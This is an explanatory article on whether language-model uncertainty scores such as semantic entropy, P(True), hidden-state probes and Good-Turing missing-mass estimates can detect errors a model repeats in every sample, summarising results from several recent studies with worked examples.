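# Can a language model's uncertainty reveal errors it never considered?

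## What uncertainty scores measure and what they can miss

A large language model, trained on very large amounts of text, writes by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. It produces false statements as fluently as true ones, so the wording seldom shows which are false. Researchers usually call these false statements hallucinations. Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that scores how likely each answer is to be wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the usual approach, in which a developer sets a threshold and flags every answer that scores above it. The system can then decline to answer, look up the answer or pass the question to a person.

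Most of these scores come from the model that wrote the answer. Such a score could plausibly flag an error when the model is split between a right answer and a wrong one, but it is less obvious that it could do so when the right answer never came up, as when a doctor misses a disease that was never on the list. Whether a score can catch that kind of error depends on what it is calculated from.

### How a model produces an answer

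A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a decoding procedure picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey by Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), gives the probability of a whole answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable ones. An answer produced by sampling is called a sample, and the same model can produce different samples for the same question.

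Many models write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates the trace token by token, just as it generates the answer, and the answer depends on the trace. If the trace narrows the options to two candidates, the model is unlikely to answer with a third. A new sample normally includes a new trace, so samples can disagree because their reasoning differed.

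### Six kinds of score

The score that takes the least compute is the probability of the answer itself, calculated as either the product of the token probabilities or the average of their logarithms, which avoids penalising long answers. This score mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about phrasing. For example, "10 cents" and "$0.10" mean the same thing, but the probability is split between them, so a model can give each wording a low probability even when the meaning of its answer never varies.

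Agreement between sampled answers can be measured without access to the model's probabilities. A self-consistency score is the share of sampled answers that match the most common one. The rationale is that an answer the model has learned will recur in every sample, while an invented one will vary. In one of many variants, *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) splits each response into separate claims and, for each pair of responses, divides the number of claims they share by the number that appear in either. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, lists sample consistency and self-reported confidence as the two families that work from text alone, which makes them suitable for commercial models that outsiders can only query.

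The best-known refinement of agreement is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it further. Their method draws ten answers and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, a judgement the researchers leave to a second language model. Semantic entropy is then the spread over the groups:

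SE = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

Here P(C) is the share of probability that falls on group C, and the sum runs over all groups. The standard version computes P(C) from the token probabilities of the sampled answers, rescaled to sum to one. A discrete version uses the fraction of answers in each group instead. Suppose ten samples fall into three groups of six, three and one. The discrete score is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats, the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms. If all ten share one meaning, the score is −(1 × ln 1) = 0. Ten answers with different meanings give the maximum, ln 10, or 2.30. The score captures slightly more than plain agreement does. A split of six, one, one, one and one has the same agreement as the first example, 0.6, but an entropy of 1.23.

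The grouping can wrongly separate answers that are consistent with each other. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave only the year and others gave the full date. The method put them into separate groups, which raised the entropy.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True). The model is given a question and a proposed answer, followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the score is the probability it assigns to "True". A second version of the prompt first lists five of the model's own samples as brainstormed ideas. In the paper's illustration, the question is who was the third president of the United States, the samples are Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson and Washington, and the proposed answer is Monroe. Kadavath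 and colleagues found that the list helped the models of that time on short-answer tasks. It might help in this illustration because the correct answer, Jefferson, appears twice. If all five samples were Monroe, the list would give the model no other answer to compare.

Stated confidence, which the literature calls verbalized confidence, is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "90%" or "almost certain". Unlike P(True), which is a probability inside the model's computation, it is generated text. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the reliability of stated confidence depends strongly on the wording of the request and the method used to extract the number.

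The last family of scores uses the model's internal state. While a model processes a token, each layer of its network produces a long vector of numbers called the hidden state. A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these vectors, using labels that mark which answers were right. It therefore requires access to the model's internals and a set of marked answers. Liang and colleagues list several probes that are instead trained to predict another score, such as semantic entropy. A probe trained on semantic entropy learns to copy that score, including its mistakes.

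### Calibration and ranking are different virtues

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches accuracy in the long run, so that about 70% of answers with 70% confidence are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. AUROC measures ranking performance as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

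If a model states 70% confidence in each of ten answers and seven are right, its calibration error is zero. But each of the 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. A threshold of 75% would reject all ten answers, and a threshold of 65% would reject none. If the model instead states 20% confidence in the seven right answers and 10% in the three wrong ones, the AUROC is a perfect 1, but the calibration error is 0.59 because the confidence in the right answers is far too low. A developer who wants to pick out the errors would much prefer the second set of scores, but someone deciding whether to rely on a single answer, given the harm a mistake could do, needs confidence that matches accuracy.

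The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It rewards both properties, and lower is better. The ten answers at 70% score 0.21, which beats the 0.25 that a constant 50% would score, even though their identical confidence can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Three ways for the right answer to be missing

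The right answer may be missing from one reasoning trace because of a mistake in that trace, while other traces for the same question reach it. It may be missing from every sample drawn but appear if more are drawn. Or the model may almost never generate it.

There is no sharp line between these cases. Let p be the chance that a single sample is right. Kadavath and colleagues estimate p by the share of samples that are correct, and use that estimate as the ground truth for P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. If the samples are independent, the chance that all n of them miss the right answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 20%, one sample misses 80% of the time, but ten samples all miss only about 11% of the time. When p is 5%, ten samples all miss 60% of the time, and a hundred all miss 0.6% of the time. When p is 0.01%, a hundred samples all miss 99% of the time, which for most purposes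 is the same as the model never producing the answer.

A small number of samples is not enough to distinguish a rare answer from one the model almost never generates. Kadavath and colleagues drew thirty samples per question, which is a lot, but an answer with a 9.5% chance of appearing in each sample would still be missing from all thirty about 5% of the time. It helps somewhat to estimate the missing mass, which is the probability that the next sample will be an answer not yet seen, but that unseen answer may also be wrong.

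Decoding settings also limit which answers can be sampled. Farquhar and colleagues sampled only from the 50 most probable tokens at each step, and among those only from the leading ones that together hold 90% of the probability. Such cut-offs are common and keep out gibberish, but an answer that needs one of the discarded tokens can never appear, however many samples one draws, even though the model gave it some probability.

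A missing hypothesis is a correct answer that appears in none of the traces or samples examined. If a trace mentions the correct answer and then rejects it, the model has made a different mistake, even though the final answers look the same.

Comparing a model's sampled answers can reveal an error even when none of them is correct. Farquhar and colleagues asked Meta's LLaMA 2 Chat 70B about the function of the protein STARD10. The model's main answer described it as a regulator of one cell-signalling pathway. Other samples gave it a role in the cell's skeleton, in the recombination of chromosomes and in the control of fat metabolism. According to the reference answer, it is a lipid transfer protein. One sample came close to this, but none stated it. Semantic entropy was still high, which was the right result, because the wrong answers differed from one another.

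### Why unanimity is ambiguous

Scores based on agreement between samples can miss an error when the model repeats it in every sample. The same model correctly answered "Portugal" in all ten samples when asked which country has fado as its national music. If it also answered "Sydney" in all ten samples when asked for the capital of Australia, agreement would be 1 and semantic entropy would be 0 for both questions. Any other score computed only from the pattern of agreement would also be the same for both, so no threshold could flag Sydney and pass Portugal.

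Liang and colleagues state a general result: if two internal states of a model produce the same outward observation, but one answer is right and the other wrong, no score computed from that observation alone can distinguish them. The standard version of semantic entropy still has this limit when it uses token probabilities, because rescaling gives a lone group a share of exactly one, whatever the probabilities were before.

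A score can still be calibrated despite this result. If 90% of a model's unanimous answers are right, giving each one 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the ranking within that set is no better than chance, as with the ten answers at 70%. A good overall AUROC can also hide the problem. Suppose every right answer is unanimous and, of ten wrong answers, eight vary across samples and two are unanimous. Agreement ranks the eight below every right answer and ties the other two with the right answers. Its AUROC is an excellent 0.9, even though it can't distinguish a fifth of the errors from right answers.

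Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer of this sort a self-consistent error. In their experiments, an error counts as self-consistent if fifteen random samples all match the model's greedy answer in meaning. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) calls errors with high agreement Ghost and those with low agreement Flickering. A wrong answer with a 95% chance per sample will still appear in all fifteen samples 46% of the time, so in some of these cases more sampling would turn up a different answer. If the model practically never generates anything else, more sampling will only produce more matching answers.

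Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with the random seed. They explicitly excluded errors learned from training data, such as common misconceptions, and systematic failures of reasoning.

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) argues that without outside knowledge, a detector can measure only the model's confidence or consistency, never factual correctness. This is a fair description of what detectors measure, but it does not imply that they all fail on unanimous errors, because confidence may still correlate with correctness. P(True) and stated confidence depend on the question and the wording of the answer, and a probe uses the model's hidden state, so any of them could give Sydney a lower score than Portugal. They are not guaranteed to, and Tan and colleagues found that P(True)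 and probes also do markedly worse on self-consistent errors than on errors that vary. Whether these scores miss unanimous errors therefore has to be tested by experiment.

Some evidence suggests that hidden states contain information that the samples do not. Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was right. They first used features of the greedy answer and 20 samples grouped by meaning, then added token probabilities and hidden states. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, the additions raised the AUROC from 0.871 to 0.908 on trivia questions and from 0.922 to 0.965 on PopQA, another set of open questions. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC barely moved, from 0.796 to 0.807. Encouragingly, the hidden states helped most with errors to which the model had given a high token probability. But all the classifiers did worse as that probability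 rose, and a high token probability is not quite the same as unanimous agreement among the samples.

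## Wrong answers repeated in every sample

### The case for agreement

Answers that resemble a model's other answers to the same question are right more often than outliers. Agreement scores depend on this. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) tested it in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, using eight datasets that covered answering questions, summarizing documents and translating questions into database queries. For each question, they drew thirty answers, five at each of six temperatures, and measured how closely each answer resembled the others, mostly by the share of words two answers had in common.

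The most practical version of their hypothesis compares each answer with all the others, right or wrong. This doesn't require knowing which answers are correct, so an answer's average similarity to the rest can serve as its confidence score. On all eight datasets, correct answers had a higher average similarity than wrong ones. For IBM's Granite 13B on CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage, the score had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85, depending on the type of average. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.80. On the same two datasets, P(True) had AUROCs of 0.59 and 0.68, and the average token probability had 0.75 and 0.74. On this evidence, average similarity looks like the best of the scores that need no training.

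The hypothesis is about averages, though, so it can hold overall and still fail badly on some questions. If all thirty answers to a question are the same wrong answer, there is no correct answer to compare them with. When Xiao and colleagues pool many questions, such a case raises the average similarity of the wrong answers, but it would take many such cases to reverse the result.

Extra training might make these cases more common. In one comparison by Xiao and colleagues, on two sets of database questions, the hypothesis held less strongly for a DeepSeek model with extra training on similar questions than for a Code Llama model that had only a few examples in its prompt. The researchers suggest that the training may have made the wrong answers less varied. That is plausible, but the models also come from different developers, so the training may not be the whole reason.

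### Two kinds of error, tested separately

Tan and colleagues isolated the errors that an average can hide. They collected wrong greedy answers to TriviaQA and to SciQ, a set of science questions, from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). For each wrong answer, they drew fifteen samples at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning as the wrong answer, and inconsistent otherwise. Their test sets for the two kinds had the same number of errors and the same number of right answers, so the amount of data can't explain a difference between the results.

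The table gives the AUROC that Tan and colleagues report for each score. The last column shows the range across all four models and both datasets.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, inconsistent errors | Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, self-consistent errors | All models and datasets, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.53–0.75 |
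| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy's AUROC falls the most, but much of the fall follows from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. They chose errors that were unanimous across samples, and semantic entropy measures little besides unanimity. If every selected error has an entropy of zero, a unanimous right answer can only tie with the errors, and a right answer that varies is rated more likely to be wrong than they are. The AUROC is then half the share of right answers that are unanimous, so a score of 0.46 would be expected if 92% of Llama's right answers were unanimous. The selection also raises semantic entropy's score on the inconsistent errors, because every one of them varied at least once.

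Two of the eight results for semantic entropy on self-consistent errors are slightly above 0.5. This is possible only if some of the selected errors had an entropy above zero when Tan and colleagues computed it from ten samples.

The decline in P(True) is more informative. Tan and colleagues used the version that shows the model no other samples, so selecting unanimous errors doesn't guarantee that P(True) will fail on them. It still fell by 0.09 to 0.15, depending on the model and dataset. A model that always gives the same wrong answer also tends to accept that answer when asked to judge it. Average token probability fell too, but selection probably explains some of that, since an answer that appears in all fifteen samples will usually have a high probability.

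The probe had the best chance of detecting these errors, because Tan and colleagues trained it on labelled examples of them. Its score still dropped from 0.92 to 0.79 for Llama on SciQ. That is far better than chance, so the hidden state carries some sign that a unanimous answer is wrong, though a weaker one than for errors that vary between samples. A probe trained on trivia and tested on science scored lower, at 0.73. Some of what a probe learns seems to be specific to the subject of its training questions, which is a problem for a developer who can't predict what users will ask.

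Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 also makes it easier for all fifteen samples to match, because it squares the token probabilities and then rescales them to sum to one. Suppose a single token decides the answer, and the model gives the wrong token a probability of 80% and the right one 20%. At a temperature of 1, the chance of fifteen wrong answers in a row is 3.5%. At 0.5, the wrong token's probability rises to 94%, and the chance of fifteen wrong answers rises to 40%. So in some self-consistent errors, the model may have given the right answer a fair amount of probability that the sampling settings hid.

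A repeated wrong answer also doesn't imply that the right one never came up. Tan and colleagues compared only final answers, so an error would count as self-consistent even if every trace had mentioned the right answer and rejected it. Reasoning might even produce more unanimous errors, if different traces share a mistaken step. The four models are also small and predate 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems.

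### How common unanimous errors are

Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as model size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed roughly level or increased slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer mistakes overall, but checking whether samples agreed could catch a smaller share of their mistakes.

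The number of self-consistent errors stays level as models grow, but that total doesn't show whether the same questions stay wrong. A larger model may correct some of a smaller model's self-consistent errors while consistently giving a wrong answer to questions on which the smaller model's answers varied. Tan and colleagues don't settle on a cause, but suggest misconceptions common in the training data or biases from the supervised stage of training. If misconceptions are the main cause, it makes sense that size doesn't help, because a larger model learns a popular mistake at least as well as a small one.

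*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of unanimous answers, those with the same meaning in every sample, are wrong. Its results for questions with unanimous answers allow a more exact estimate. Semantic entropy gives all these questions the same score, and when every score is the same, the area under the precision-recall curve, which the paper reports, equals the share of right answers. By this estimate, 44% of the unanimous answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B were wrong on a Chinese set of short factual questions, and 25% were wrong on TriviaQA. For Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B, 23% and 14% were wrong.

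This variation makes unanimous answers hard to calibrate. Qwen3-8B's results on TriviaQA support 75% confidence in its unanimous answers, but that figure would be 19 percentage points too high on the Chinese questions.

Ma and colleagues propose a score, semantic energy, that can differ between two unanimous answers. A model computes a raw score called a logit for each possible token, then converts the logits into probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between logits and discards their overall level, so semantic energy uses the logits directly. It averages the logits over the tokens of each sampled answer, adds up these averages for the answers that share a meaning, divides by the number of samples and reverses the sign, so that low energy means high confidence. The idea is that logits tend to be higher for material the model saw often in training, so their level may distinguish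 a well-learned answer from a poorly learned one.

On unanimous answers, semantic energy had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, while semantic entropy can't do better than 0.5. This is a real gain, but a filter based on it would still let through many errors or reject many right answers. The method also has a theoretical weakness, which Ma and colleagues partly acknowledge. The usual training objective doesn't fix the level of the logits, because adding the same constant to all of them changes no probability. Any information the level carries about knowledge is therefore a by-product of training.

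They repeated the experiment on the Chinese questions with Qwen3-8B's reasoning switched on and found a similar advantage over semantic entropy. They discarded the reasoning traces and scored only the final responses, so the result doesn't show whether the right answer had appeared in them.

### Confident errors about facts the model knows

Sometimes a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence even though it answers the same question correctly in another context. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, as did Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) in a larger follow-up, *HACK*. They first asked each question in a plain format and collected six answers, one greedy and five sampled. If all six matched the reference answer, they counted the fact as known. They then put harmless text before the question and checked whether the greedy answer was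 still right.

*HACK* reports that a model can get a question wrong under one prompt even though it answers correctly under another. When asked plainly for the national animal of Greenland, Llama 3.1 8B answered "polar bear". When the prompt first told it to be truthful and meticulously accurate, it answered "Arctic fox". Across three models, two datasets and several styles of altered prompt, the models gave wrong answers to between 3% and 14% of the questions whose answers they knew. The added text may not be responsible for all of these errors, because the plain prompt included three worked examples and the altered prompts only one.

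Simhi and colleagues measured confidence in these errors by the probability of the first token, by its lead over the next most likely token and by semantic entropy. For each measure they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors fell on the confident side, compared with 10% to 40% in the earlier paper. These confident errors don't appear to be a random selection. If they were, the percentages would mean little, because any threshold on an imperfect score leaves some errors on the wrong side. On Natural Questions, a harder set of factual questions, the confident errors under one style of prompt overlapped with those under another by 13% to 41% on average, depending on the model and measure. Equally large random selections of errors overlapped by 4% to 14% on average.

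Training a model to follow instructions seems to make it more confident in its errors. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, the base version of Mistral 7B gave the first token of its answer a probability of at least 0.5 in about a fifth of its errors. The instruction-tuned version gave it at least 0.9 in about the same share of its errors. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model was as confident in its errors as the 9-billion one, or slightly more so.

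In these cases, the chance that a single sample is right depends on the prompt as well as the model. It can be close to one in the plain format and close to zero after a sentence of preamble. A developer who uses only the prompt with the preamble could draw a hundred samples and never see the right answer, even though the model gives it readily in the plain format.

These are a small minority of errors, however. Llama 3.1 8B passed the six-answer test on 66% of TriviaQA questions. It answered about 5% of those wrong under the altered prompts, or about 3% of all questions. It failed all six attempts on another 31% of questions.

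Hidden states were more useful for detecting confident errors in *HACK* than in Tan's experiments. Methods that declined to answer when confidence was low did well on errors in general but much worse on confident errors. A simple probe of the hidden states did only slightly worse on confident errors, and a probe trained with extra examples of them did best. The results may differ from Tan's partly because Simhi and colleagues studied only facts the model knew, so the hidden state may still have contained some trace of the right answer. Tan's set mixes these cases with questions for which the model may have had no better answer.

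### Asking a second model

Another model may not share the errors that the first one makes consistently. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Earlier cross-checks sampled answers from two models and compared them. Tan and colleagues say this takes 10 to 20 extra generations per question, and they wanted a method that needed less computation.

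Their cross-model probe gives the question and the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier. The verifier writes nothing. It processes the text once, and a probe trained on its hidden state estimates whether the answer is wrong. A weighted average then combines this estimate with that of a probe on the first model:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × verifier's probe

The researchers set λ, a weight between 0 and 1, to the value that worked best on held-out questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the combination raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. Across all models and datasets, the gain was 0.01 to 0.08 when the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, and 0.05 to 0.10 when they were trained and tested on different datasets.

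Some of this gain comes from using a stronger model. Tan and colleagues tried four verifiers on the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-7B, whose own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. With Qwen2.5-72B as verifier, the AUROC was 0.869, but the best value of λ was 1, so the first model's probe contributed nothing. A developer who can run a 72-billion-parameter model on every question might do better to have it answer the questions itself. A weaker verifier also helped. Llama 3.2 3B scored only 0.813 alone, below the original probe, yet the combination reached 0.845, so the two probes must have caught partly different errors. Mistral 12B also gained 0.08 on SciQ from a Qwen verifier that was only slightly larger.

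The developer of the strongest available model has no stronger model to use as a verifier, so the gains from small verifiers, which were 0.01 to 0.02, better indicate how much cross-checking could help in that case.

The 9.6% is encouraging but hard to interpret. The larger model knows more, so it would avoid many of the smaller one's errors even if the two had the same blind spots. The figure also has to be compared with Llama's rate of self-consistent errors on all questions. If that rate is only a few per cent, then 9.6% would mean that a self-consistent error by Qwen makes one by Llama more likely. The other 90.4% include any questions on which Llama wavered or settled on a different wrong answer, as well as those it got right. Comparing the two models' answers would flag Qwen's errors in all these cases, but it would also raise a false alarm whenever Qwen was right and Llama wrong.

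In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of models of similar size. For errors on facts that both models knew, they report an overlap of 0.09 to 0.16 and conclude that the errors differ greatly between models. They describe the denominator as all questions that neither model consistently failed. That can't be right, because no model got more than 14% of its known questions wrong, so the overlap could not reach 0.16. They probably divided by the number of questions that at least one of the two models got wrong. If so, two models that each failed on a random 10% of the questions would have an overlap of about 0.05, because both would fail on 1% and at least one would fail on 19%. The observed overlap is therefore low, but it is two or three times what independent errors would produce.

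A second model can still help when the two models share some errors, because they can be wrong on the same question and give different answers. The risk that both give the same wrong answer is greatest where a false belief is widespread in text they both learned from. Neither study measured how much errors overlap between two large, recent models of similar ability, the pair that a developer with demanding questions would most want to compare. A verifier also only judges the answer it is given, so asking a second model to propose other answers is a separate task.

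### Rewording the question

If changing the prompt can turn a right answer into a wrong one, it should sometimes do the reverse. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia might still answer "Canberra" when asked where the Australian parliament sits. Asking both questions would then expose a conflict that repeating the first question never would.

Feng, Htut and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*, built a score called DiverseAgentEntropy on this idea. The method generates several questions that depend on the same fact, including paraphrases and questions that approach it from a different perspective. Five copies of one model, which they call agents, each answer a different question. Each agent then receives the question and answer of another agent whose answer differs, and either keeps its answer or revises it. The exchange ends when all five agree, when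 every agent has kept its answer for two rounds, or when it reaches a fixed limit. The score is the entropy of the final answers, with less weight on agents that changed theirs often.

Over five datasets, the new score had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy, rising from 0.792 to 0.833 for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 0.694 to 0.713 for Llama 3 70B. The biggest gain was Claude's on FreshQA, a set of general questions, where the AUROC rose from 0.694 to 0.836. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the new score's AUROC was still poor, at 0.624 for Claude and 0.592 for Llama. If the training data repeats a mistake in many forms, a new wording may well produce the same mistake.

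Feng and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately by letting the system decline to answer when the responses disagreed too much. The table shows its accuracy on the questions it answered and how many it declined.

| Method | Claude 3 Sonnet, accuracy | Claude 3 Sonnet, declined | Llama 3 70B, accuracy | Llama 3 70B, declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question five times | 82.3% | 12.9% | 79.4% | 3.5% |
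| Five paraphrases | 81.5% | 14.9% | 81.8% | 8.4% |
| Five different questions on the same fact | 85.8% | 34.2% | 81.1% | 12.1% |
| Agents, lenient threshold | 85.2% | 14.2% | 82.6% | 5.5% |
| Agents, strict threshold | 88.3% | 21.6% | 84.1% | 8.4% |

Paraphrasing alone did not help Claude. It improved Llama's accuracy, but Llama also declined more than twice as many questions. More varied questions helped Claude, but it declined a third of them, presumably because new wordings change right answers as well as wrong ones. The exchange between agents recovered most of those losses. It fully corrected 18% of Claude's wrong cases and 27% of Llama's, while 2.5% of Claude's right cases and 8.9% of Llama's became partly wrong. It also takes considerably more computation, since every question requires five conversations of several rounds.

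In a small experiment, the most relevant one for a missing answer, Feng and colleagues ran the full exchange on 50 questions that the model definitely couldn't answer. The agents converged on "I don't know" in 54% of cases and never agreed in 36%. In the remaining 10%, or five questions, they agreed on a wrong answer, which no measure of disagreement could flag. Feng and colleagues also prove that the agents' answers approach the model's true belief as the questions and rounds increase, but the proof doesn't cover such cases because it assumes that the model knows the answer and that the exchanges mostly move the agents towards it.

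*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many errors rewording could expose in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The researchers asked each question in up to thirty paraphrases, with several instructions and five decoding settings. If any combination produced the right answer, they labelled the original error a semantic illusion. If none did, and the model never expressed uncertainty, they labelled it a confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues, who also included Gal, use the word in almost the opposite sense, for errors that change with the random seed rather than errors that persist through every seed and wording tried.

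With ten paraphrases, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. The 62% figure overstates what rewording can do about errors repeated in every sample. A correct answer under a different decoding setting was enough for an error to count as a semantic illusion, so some of these are ordinary inconsistent errors that plain resampling would reveal. With so many attempts, a lucky guess can also be counted as knowledge. Kim and colleagues recognise that the labels depend on the conditions tested, and they treat the share of confabulations as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge, since further paraphrases can only lower it.

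Even when the right answer appeared, it was rare. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered 17% of the thirty paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%, so a majority vote over paraphrases would usually return the same wrong answer. Paraphrasing works better as a warning sign, because a single different answer is enough to show disagreement. If the answers to different paraphrases are independent, five paraphrases would produce at least one right answer about 61% of the time for Gemma and 50% for Llama.

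Allowing the model to express doubt had a much larger effect on the confabulations. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", the share of confabulations fell from 36% to 4%. Nearly all the errors that left this category moved to a separate one for expressed uncertainty. However, an error counted as expressed uncertainty if the model admitted doubt even once under any of the conditions, so the model may still have given a confident wrong answer to the user's original question.

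Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed about half of the confabulations that remained and 36% of the semantic illusions. Miss rates varied widely between detectors, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for the confabulations, so the average is a poor guide to any particular detector. Detectors that used the model's internal states were better at catching confabulations than semantic illusions. This result and the probe results from Tan and from Simhi make the hidden state the most promising place to look for a warning when neither resampling nor rewording changes the answer.

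## Estimating the answers that sampling has not shown

A set of samples contains some information about the answers outside it. If twenty samples give twenty different answers, the next one will probably be new too, but if all twenty agree, it probably won't be. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts how Ronald Fisher and two colleagues applied this idea in the 1940s, using counts of rare species to learn about the part of an animal population that nobody had yet observed.

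### How long an answer can stay hidden

If an answer has probability p in each sample, K independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. To bound the probability of an answer that has not appeared, we can set (1 − p)ᴷ equal to 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives K ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/K. If an answer is missing from a hundred samples, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3%. After a thousand samples the limit is 0.3%. After twenty it is 14%, so an answer's absence from twenty samples is weak evidence that the model would never give it.

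The formula applies to one question at a time, and averages over many questions can mislead. Suppose the right answer has an average probability of 5% across a set of questions. If the probability is 5% on every question, a hundred samples per question will miss the right answer on about 0.6% of them. If it is 10% on half the questions and zero on the rest, either a hundred or a million samples per question will miss the right answer on about half of them.

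The bound also applies to only one answer at a time. If a model chooses evenly among 10,000 answers, each answer missing after 100 samples has a probability below 3%, but together the missing answers hold 99% of the probability. The missing mass, which is the total probability of all the answers that have not appeared, measures how much is still unseen.

### The share of answers seen once

Missing mass looks impossible to estimate, since it depends on the probabilities of answers nobody has seen. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, gets around this by using the answers that have appeared exactly once:

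estimated missing mass = number of answers seen exactly once ÷ number of samples

*Forking* (2026) gives the identity behind this estimate. For an answer with probability p, the chance that K samples miss it and the next one produces it is p(1 − p)ᴷ. Summing this over all answers gives the expected missing mass after K samples. The chance that the answer appears exactly once in K + 1 samples is (K + 1) × p(1 − p)ᴷ, because its single appearance could be in any of the K + 1 positions. Summing this over all answers gives the expected number of answers seen exactly once in K + 1 samples, and dividing that number by K + 1 gives the expected missing mass after K samples.

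On average, the estimate is exactly right for a set with one fewer sample. This difference matters only when there are very few samples. After one sample, for example, the estimate is 1 whatever the model's distribution.

Suppose twenty samples contain six different answers, which appear 12, 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times. Four answers appear exactly once, so the estimated missing mass, which is the chance that the next sample will give a seventh answer, is 4/20, or 0.2. If all twenty samples give the same answer, no answer appears exactly once and the estimate is 0, even if that answer is wrong.

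An estimate of zero is too confident even as a description of the model. If all other answers are treated as a single alternative, the bound above implies that they could still hold up to 14% of the probability after twenty identical samples. The estimate also depends on how the answers are grouped. If the twelve matching answers were all worded differently and the grouping step counted each as a separate answer, they would add twelve singletons and raise the estimate from 0.2 to 0.8.

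*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies the estimate to facts in training data, quotes a guarantee on its accuracy. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error after N samples is no more than

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

At 95% confidence, this error bound is 1.18 for twenty samples, which is uninformative because a probability can't be off by more than 1. For a thousand samples, it is 0.16. These are worst-case figures across all distributions. The typical error is smaller, but a Good-Turing estimate from ten or twenty samples is only a rough indication.

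The estimate can also correct semantic entropy. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that discrete semantic entropy can be too low with few samples because it ignores meanings that haven't appeared. A correction that Chao and Shen developed for ecology scales down the observed frequencies to leave room for the missing mass and gives more weight to rare groups. For the split of 12, 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, this raises the entropy from 1.23 to 1.58 nats. For twenty identical answers, the estimated missing mass is zero, so the corrected entropy is still zero.

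Estimating how many distinct answers remain is harder than estimating their total probability, because a tiny probability can be spread over any number of answers. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) attempts this for a model's knowledge, such as the theorems it could name. It uses a smoothed form of Good-Turing that combines the numbers of items seen once, twice and so on, up to k times. The choice of k limits how large the estimate can be. When the method extrapolates to a sample a hundred times larger, the estimated number of unseen items can't exceed 2.7 times the number seen if k is 1, or 7.2 times if k is 2.

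### The model's distribution and the truth

Missing mass is a fact about the model, not the chance that the right answer is missing.

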